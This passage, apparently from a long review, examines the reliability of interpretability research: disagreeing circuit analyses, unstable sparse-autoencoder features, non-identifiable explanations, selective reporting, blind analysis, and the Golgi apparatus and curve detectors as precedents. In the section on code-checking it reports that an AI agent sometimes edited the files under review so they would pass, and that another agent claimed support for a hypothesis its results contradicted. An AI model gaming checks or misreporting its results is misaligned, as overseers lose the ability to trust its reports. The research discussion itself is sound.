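| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Among pairs of circuits of equal size, 27.5% of the discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% of the random pairs, so the discovered circuits contain information about the network. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits look more stable, but only because that many random edges touch almost every component, which leads the program to give all or nearly all of these circuits the same uninformative statement. Repeatability alone therefore doesn't show that an analysis is informative about the model.

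The 27.5% average also makes the discovered circuits look a little better than they should, because it includes the two largest sizes, where disagreement was impossible. At every size up to 2,000 edges, between a third and three fifths of pairs disagreed.

These results come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a Pythia model but had not done so when the paper appeared. The grid also gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas analysts often keep the software's defaults. Two analysts would therefore probably agree more often than Mahale's figures suggest, but because they shared settings, just as laboratories agreed about mesosomes because they used similar chemicals.

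### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task that the induction circuit performs. A model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should then produce the target.

The researchers wrote four sets of prompts, each using words of a different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth set with a natural mixture. They ran the circuit-finding software three times for each set on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with the same set overlapped by an average of 38.5%, compared with 36.6% for two found with different sets. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and in most of the models rarer words also gave larger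 circuits. Someone comparing the diagrams could easily have concluded that the models process rare words by a special mechanism.

Makou and colleagues found little sign that edges were specialised for particular sets of words. They started with the edges common to all five sets and added those found with only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other words by 81% to 97% as much as on the words they were found with. In the four larger models, the edges found with at least three of the five sets were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly. In these models, the researchers also transferred the internal state at the last word from one prompt to another with words of a different frequency. The output followed the transferred state at least 94% of the time.

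To check that these tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to switch between two rules depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, removing one group of components damaged only the copying, and removing another damaged only the memorised answers. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by just 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks designed to have them.

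If the same is true of the "Mary" task, Mahale's analyses may have found many versions of one mechanism, and the disagreement would be mostly about which edges to list. Mahale's answer is that the circuits did not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong, in the sense that both got it right or both got it wrong, 60.3% of the time. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree 59.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

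κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Two problems weaken this answer. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names, so they can't show whether working circuits share a mechanism. Kappa was also close to zero for circuits that were right 95% of the time, but there it depends entirely on whether their rare mistakes fall on the same examples. Two circuits could use the same mechanism and still make mistakes on different examples, because the substitute signals disturb them differently.

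The same reasoning counts against one piece of evidence on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so they would have agreed on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism either. Makou and colleagues' case depends on experiments in which they moved edges and internal states between conditions, and Mahale did not run those.

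The two studies also used different methods to find circuits. Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and checked the effect of each removal. Mahale used faster methods that estimate the importance of each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which can leave edges that don't connect into a working circuit. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these faster methods at the same circuit size, its circuits for the four larger models got only 2% to 15% of answers right. Some of the disagreement Mahale found may therefore come from circuits that left out part of the mechanism. If so, the network could still have a single mechanism, even though the analysts would have reported different circuits.

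Researchers also differ in how they test a finished circuit. Some keep only the edges the software selected, while others keep every edge that leaves any component with a selected edge. For the edges common to all five sets of words, the looser rule raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Makou and colleagues recommend the stricter rule, and advise running the software at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs.

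### Sparse autoencoders trained more than once

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on the random seed. The choice of seed should not matter if the SAE is finding the features that the network really uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs, trained on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each SAE appeared in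 none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on the detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a label about characters inside longer words. On average, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better-scoring labels. But a researcher with only one SAE could not have told from a good label that the feature would be missing from another run.

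Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used an easier test that compared only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features were more often about spelling or punctuation, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

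The unstable features were not just noise. Individually they rarely came back, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, along different directions each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features. They placed 80 features freely in a 32-dimensional space and squeezed another 20 into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

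More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older SAE design, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active entries, had almost no unstable features. However, it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer design. A researcher can therefore get more repeatable features by accepting a worse reconstruction.

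Most of the stable features disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, although labels for the random network could still score well. Training several SAEs is therefore a useful addition to scoring labels. It can't catch every artefact, because some, such as feature absorption, come from the sparsity penalty and may well recur in every SAE that uses one.

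The size of the dictionary also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction by supplying information the smaller SAE had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there.

A larger SAE dictionary can combine existing features into new entries, as well as adding missing ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine entries, one for each combination, and needs only one. Both describe the same activations, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real SAEs by training another SAE on the dictionary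 itself, which split an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible advice for using an SAE as a tool, but it is an odd way to find out what a network's basic features are.

### When the evidence fits more than one explanation

Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, however careful they are. Statisticians call a question like this non-identifiable, because the possible evidence fits more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network's behaviour.

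A very small network shows how they can fail to. It has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Programmers call this function XOR. The network has four hidden units, and each sets negative values to zero:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = max(0, a + b)

h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

It answers 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

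| a | b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst keeps only h₁ and h₂, finds that they give the right answer every time, and reports that the network checks whether either input is larger than the other. Another keeps only h₃ and h₄ and reports that the network counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if both are. Both circuits have perfect faithfulness, and each has two hidden units and six connections, so the analysts can't use simplicity to choose between them.

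Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the same function, then checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logical operations, such as "a or b", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

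When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because this left less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

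Many of these explanations probably differ only slightly, for instance by one unnecessary connection, so the totals overstate the disagreement. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large one. But the two accounts of the four-unit network describe different algorithms, and even careful testing on all four possible inputs would not show which is right.

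Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on what evidence the analyst collects. If both inputs are 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are zero, so the first analyst predicts the answer 0. The second analyst's units give 1 − 0 = 1, which matches the whole network's answer. Removing units shows that each pair is a backup for the other, like the backup heads in GPT-2, so neither report is complete. Only a description of all four units would pass a test that required an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. In a language model, though, nothing much smaller than the whole model might pass a test that strict.

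Méloux and colleagues point out that people don't always need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Either account of the small network is enough to predict its answers to the four usual inputs. Disagreement between analysts therefore doesn't prove that one of them imagined a circuit, just as the Greenwich schoolboys' agreement didn't prove that the canals existed.

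Other uses are more demanding. An engineer who had read only one of the two reports and wanted to stop the small network from computing XOR would remove two units and find that the network still computed it. An auditor needs a result that a second auditor would also reach. Regulators could make auditors agree by prescribing the settings, but the result they agreed on could still be wrong. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so confirm, for example, that it will never lie. One circuit or one dictionary out of many is not enough for that, because the model could lie through a mechanism that the analysis left out.

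## What published interpretability work reports and leaves out

Before starting, Mahale committed to running 15,840 analyses of one circuit and reporting them all, and so could measure how often they disagreed. Most papers describe one analysis and a few examples, so readers have to guess what else the researchers tried.

### Twenty examples from a million features

If researchers train an SAE with a million features and publish twenty that have striking, accurate labels, readers can't tell from those twenty whether the SAE is good, because a terrible one could also contain twenty like them.

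| Share of labels that are accurate | Accurate labels in the dictionary | Could a paper show 20? | Accurate labels in a random sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | Yes | Almost always 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | Yes | 0 to 3 |
| 30% | 300,000 | Yes | 21 to 39 |
| 90% | 900,000 | Yes | 84 to 95 |

The ranges in the last column cover at least 95% of samples. If 1% of labels were accurate, someone reading features in random order would have to read about 2,000 to find twenty accurate labels. Software that sorts the labels by score finds them immediately.

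A random sample of 100 takes perhaps an afternoon to read. If 70 of the labels turn out to be accurate, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

so the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 61% and 79%. The size of the dictionary makes almost no difference to this range.

Such a sample gives little information about anything rare. If one label in a thousand has a serious fault, the dictionary contains 1,000 faulty labels, but a sample of 100 will miss them all about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Anyone who plans to rely on a particular feature, such as one for deception, has to test that feature.

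The average can mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2025 that a uniform sample gives a feature that is hardly ever active the same weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose 90% of features have good labels and are active on one token in 10,000, while the other 10% have bad labels and are active on one in 1,000. A uniform sample will suggest that 90% of labels are good. But among the features active on an ordinary sentence, the share is

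(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 47%

### What reviews of the literature found

Biologists use interpretability methods to find out which parts of a DNA sequence a network relies on. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, had a language model extract details from 3,575 papers in genomics and related fields. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretability method, and in nearly half they relied on judging the results by eye. Most papers reported one to three successes, typically without saying how many cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed. The search also matched phrases such as "feature importance", which people use for much simpler models, so many of these papers may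 not concern neural networks.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how misleading a few good examples could be. They applied five methods to three networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. They compared the stretch of DNA that each method marked as most important with the binding site known from experiments. For one protein with a long, distinctive site, the typical overlap was more than half. For two others it was close to zero on most sequences, but it was still easy to find one where a method had marked exactly the right place.

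The networks may have responded to the overall mix of DNA letters, which no short highlight would capture, rather than to the binding sites of those two proteins. Either way, a biologist who saw only the good examples would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The two methods that agreed best shared, on average, about two thirds of the positions on their lists of the 20 most important. Zhou and colleagues describe the pair's average overlap of 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but they calculated overlap by dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. By that measure, two lists that share 13 of their 20 positions score 13/27, or 0.48.

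Papers on language models also often omit the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that a patch does not switch on a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers stated these assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of an argument for the assumptions, and three more partly did so. The other two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, were about how interpretability methods fail.

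Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. Some of the coding is debatable. Lin and Liu recorded that Wang and colleagues, who found the "Mary" circuit, offered no test that could have refuted their claims, even though Wang's team had searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose gaps in the circuit and had reported a large gap.

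Lin and Liu extended their analysis to 30 papers, for which two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they were unlikely to find one without opening the papers. Either 19 or 26 papers used a validation score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only weakly about how much each paper disclosed (kappa = 0.26).

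As a modest remedy, Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if that assumption failed. They accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate.

### Running the code

Even a careful reader can't tell from a paper whether the code does what the paper describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads a report, runs the code and fills in a checklist. The checklist covers whether the results support the conclusions, whether the agent can reproduce the results and whether they hold for other models or data. They tried the agent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people.

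In some of the AI-produced projects, the results contradicted the conclusions. One agent repeated the study of the "Mary" circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the network.

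The human projects had problems as well. One paper reported a probing analysis and tests of resistance to attack, but its public code included neither. Nobody outside the team can use that code to check these results, though they may still be correct.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the results and conclusions fitted together. These figures are hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times on each project and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. Suppose the agent wrongly fails a sound project on 5% of checks, and its errors are independent. Over three runs of ten checks, the chance that a perfectly sound project fails at least once is

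1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Some checks were also for tidiness, such as whether a project contained duplicate code. AI agents had produced two thirds of the projects, so the figures don't describe the published literature.

To compare the agent with human reviewers, three of the researchers filled in the same checklists, with one person reviewing each project. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had missed. It agreed with them more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

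### What laboratories have disclosed

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and gave a rough success rate for their method. They built a partial replacement for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and graphed how the features active on a prompt influenced each other and the answer. They said this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". In one example, the model appears to choose a rhyming word before it writes the line. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

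These figures tell readers far more than the examples alone. But the people who made the graphs also judged whether they were "satisfying", and people can be satisfied with a graph that is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues took a useful precaution against this by settling the features' labels and groupings before measuring the effects of intervening on those features in the real model.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a negative result from testing whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting that a user has harmful intentions. Some of the prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on another with different sources and unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe on the model's activations was almost perfect on both sets. A detector that used a single SAE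 feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the test prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have used that as a shortcut. They admit that removing the flaw made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the ordinary probe also benefited. They still decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research but keep SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

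They published these results in a list of research notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper", so anyone who reviewed only formal papers would have missed them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had already reported that surprisingly few negative results on SAEs had been published, and that the promising results each came from a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. Its two lead researchers had written an earlier post on the same work, and in the later *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described their results as now "substantially more negative". By February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues could refer to a growing number of negative results.

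Selective reporting is hard to prove when researchers do not disclose it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is about explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In its example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Under the lender's own rule, it should have given her the explanation with the fewest changes, which was that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often couldn't detect this kind of selection. Explanations varied more with ordinary choices of settings than with deliberate cherry-picking. They concluded that it is better to fix the procedure in advance than to look for cheating afterwards.

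### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Particle physicists often hide the result from themselves until they have settled their procedure. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example from 1933, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he had his machinist choose one near 340 degrees and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

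Roodman also describes a reason to think that physicists need such precautions. To check how well a set of measurements agree, physicists calculate

χ² = sum of ((measurement − average) / stated error)²

Chi-squared measures how much results scatter compared with their stated errors. For 14 measurements with correct error estimates, it should be about 13. Fourteen measurements of the ratio of the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson gave 4.5, which is closer agreement than expected, and a value that low occurs by chance only 1.5% of the time. The physicists could have overestimated their errors, or they could have kept looking for mistakes until their results matched earlier ones.

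An experiment called KTeV used a program to hide the answer. The program showed the physicists only

hidden value = s × real value + C

where C was a secret random number and s was secretly either 1 or −1. Suppose a correction to the data raised the hidden value from 0.0310 to 0.0316. The physicists could see that the correction mattered, but not whether it had moved the real value up or down, or closer to what theorists expected. They revealed the answer one week before they announced it.

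The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used its hardware to hide the result from its own physicists. It measured a magnetic property of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory, so everybody knew which result would be exciting. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that the main clock ran at a frequency that only two outsiders knew. Its secret offset was in the range of 25 parts per million. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million, so the offset was large enough to hide the answer.

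Blinding can also end a line of research. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks was correcting its data in several ways and choosing which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on free quarks.

An interpretability team could use this kind of blinding with little effort. A program would mix the passages that activate each feature with passages that score highly along random directions, and would hide which were which until the team had settled how to write labels and which features to exclude. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly hid the source of their sentences from annotators, and Wood had proposed hiding the choice of screen from Blondlot's photographer.

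Blind analyses are harder to design, take longer and can involve working on fake data, which some scientists consider a waste, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blinding to psychologists, notes that it needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to analyse them. One of these parties can be software, as KTeV's program was.

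Researchers also have to accept what they find when they unblind their data. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives the unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding, unless people would think you stupid not to change it. Its example of an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate appeared at midnight on the first weekend of the month.

### Setting the threshold first

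Researchers can also leave the data visible but decide in advance what will count as success. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before the analysis for a complete description of a tiny language model that matches brackets. One required the average difference between the description's predictions and the model's to be below 0.0001. The actual difference was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold.

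The description passed the other three tests, but McCann acknowledges that those passes mean nothing. One test compared the description's weights with the model's, and McCann had built the description from the model's weights. The other two required predicted effects of interventions to correlate with measured effects at above 0.99. The method originally planned for predicting the effects gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann kept the threshold but replaced the method with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so the description could not fail either test.

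The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the description to four other networks trained on the same task. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, a clear failure that led McCann to hypothesize that the networks do the same computation in coordinates rotated relative to one another.

Other researchers have used advance plans to report unwelcome results. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle the intermediate steps of a calculation, includes a table that separates planned analyses from those added later. The table lists one planned test as "unclear" because it found a gain of 6.4 percentage points, below the threshold of 8.25, and another as impossible to score because it failed its sanity check. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features and found the reverse. The researchers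 had fixed every choice beforehand and analysed the data once, so they could not have steered the result. But a plan made in advance does not show that the measure was good, as McCann's three empty passes demonstrate.

### The case for looking first

Nobody can set a sensible threshold for a phenomenon they haven't noticed yet. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes and argue that descriptive work is essential while the field is still looking for the right concepts. They think the best test of a method is what people discover with it. This is a good defence of exploration, but Lowell could have used it to defend the canals he reported seeing on Mars, so it doesn't establish that a particular discovery is real.

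Physicists searching for new particles have a similar difficulty. If they know where a particle should appear, they can hide that region of the data, but an open-ended search has no specific region to hide. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) argues that traditional blinding may not suit many such searches. Roodman agrees that these searches are hard to blind but warns that they may also be the most vulnerable to bias, since several statistically significant peaks have turned out to be artefacts.

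Blinding need not stop people from noticing surprises. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that it exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can prompt new ideas and closer scrutiny of the method. Physicists can also explore part of the data freely, settle on a method and then apply it to the rest. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that they must leave the explored part out of the final analysis for the result to be fully blind. That is a real sacrifice when the data took years to collect, but a researcher with a million-feature SAE loses very little. They can browse a thousand features for as long as they like, write down what they think they have found, and test it on 100 drawn at random from the other 999,000.

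## Structures that passed hard tests

Scientists can also be wrong to doubt a structure. Biologists argued for more than fifty years about whether the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell, was real or an artifact of the stain used to see it, and it turned out to be real. Some interpretations of neural networks have also held up well under hard tests, although later work has changed how researchers describe what they found.

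### The Golgi apparatus

In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a stain for nerve cells. He hardened brain tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaked it in silver nitrate, which turned a few whole cells black and left the rest clear. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) reports that the stain usually marks 1% to 5% of the cells, and that nobody knows why it marks those. In April 1898 Golgi used it to show a fine network inside the nerve cells of an owl.

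There were good reasons to doubt that the Golgi apparatus existed. The stain often failed in other laboratories and also marked many other structures. Nobody could see the network in living cells (Farquhar and Palade, 1998, *The Golgi apparatus*). Golgi had also already made a serious mistake with the same stain. He believed that nerve fibres throughout the brain joined into a single continuous net, but he was looking at the fibres of separate cells lying across each other. Since he reported both the real network and the false one using the same stain, nobody could have told which was real by judging his skill or his instrument.

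Golgi announced the network inside the cell only when he and his assistant Emilio Veratti could produce it reliably. Golgi's rival, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, later recalled that he had probably seen it years earlier with a gold stain, but he could not repeat the result and did not publish it.

Other biologists soon found the network in many kinds of cell using a different stain, based on osmium. Golgi also saw that in the mucus-producing cells of a frog's stomach, the network lay towards the side where the mucus comes out, which would be odd for a random deposit. But both stains worked by depositing metal in dead tissue, so they could have shared a fault, just as the laboratories that photographed mesosomes shared one. Some of the first biologists to use electron microscopes also doubted the network, and attributed it to membranes that had formed while the specimen was being prepared.

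From 1954 onwards, better electron micrographs convinced most sceptics that the Golgi apparatus was real. They showed a stack of flattened sacs, surrounded by small bubbles, in the part of the cell where the old stains had shown a network. Albert Dalton and Marie Felix also found osmium deposited in the sacs, which connected the new pictures with the old ones. Later work showed that osmium stains only one side of the stack.

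These pictures were not fully independent of the earlier evidence. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* notes that routine electron microscopy also relies on heavy metals and dried specimens, and the mesosome looked just as convincing in such pictures. In the 1960s, biologists found a different kind of evidence. Some broke cells open, separated the fragments and found that the Golgi fraction was rich in an enzyme that attaches galactose, a sugar, to proteins. Others gave cells radioactive sugars and found the radioactivity in the stacks. There is no reason to expect a fold produced by a fixative to contain a particular enzyme or to collect sugar while the cell was alive.

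The new methods could also produce artefacts. In an early attempt to isolate the apparatus, carbohydrates caused a chemical test to falsely indicate DNA. The case became strong because the methods were unlikely to go wrong in the same way and showed what the structure does as well as what it looks like.

### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a team mostly at OpenAI reported that an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 contains neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together the neurons cover every orientation. Many researchers doubted that single neurons had such simple meanings, so the team chose a case it could test thoroughly.

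Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested ten of these neurons in *Curve Detectors*. They drew artificial curves in many combinations of orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

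In a blind test, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups, such as "curve" and "unrelated", without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest activations came almost entirely from images he had called curves. But he had put many images that activated the neuron more weakly into other groups. Images of curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation.

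The team attributed the rest to noise and sorting mistakes. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really in the picture. The team used software to draw what had activated the neuron in each image, saw subtle curves in many of the drawings, and concluded that the neuron was better than a person at finding them.

People may have missed faint curves in the disputed photographs, but that claim is the weakest part of the case. Lowell also believed that people who saw no canals had missed them. The software makes its drawings from the neurons in the previous layer, some of which respond to curves themselves, so it might draw a clear curve where the photograph contains very little of one. A second person could have judged the disputed photographs blind, mixed with others that had not activated the neuron.

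The best evidence comes from the weights that connect simpler curve neurons in the previous layer to the later ones, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of photographs. For two neurons with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. For neurons with other orientations, the pattern rotates to match.

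They then tested this account by setting the weights of a new network by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its neurons responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. If the researchers had misunderstood how the trained neurons work, a network built from their description would probably not have behaved so similarly. The comparison used only artificial curves, though, so it could not show whether another kind of image also activates the trained neurons. Olah and colleagues accept that they had not ruled out rare cases of this kind.

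Later work supported the basic claim but revised the details. The ten neurons had left gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network and found features that filled several of these gaps. One neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations split mainly into three features, two that each responded to one orientation and one that still responded to both. This last feature shrank as the sparsity penalty rose, so it may have been an artifact of the SAE.

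In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) went further and argued that the separate curve detectors are fragments of one structure. They used an SAE variant that groups its entries into blocks, so a feature can occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. One block was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's activations traced a closed loop. On this account, each neuron or SAE feature covers one stretch of the loop, and the number of detectors found depends on the method.

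This result also needs caution. Fel and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with planted loops, spheres and other shapes. It recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. But they generated the data using the same assumptions they built into the method. They also report that the three slowest patterns of variation around the loop account for 89% of the block's variance, far from the random baseline. However, slow patterns would dominate most quantities that change smoothly as a curve turns, so that figure alone is not strong evidence for a special code.

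Nobody has overturned the claim that these neurons respond to curves, but the idea that each neuron is a separate unit is less secure. Similarly, electron microscopes confirmed that the Golgi apparatus was real but changed the picture of it by showing that it was made of stacked sacs.

### An algorithm for adding around a clock

The most complete reading of a trained network may be in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, the way people add hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The main network had one layer and used 113 in place of 12.

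They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The identities give

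cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

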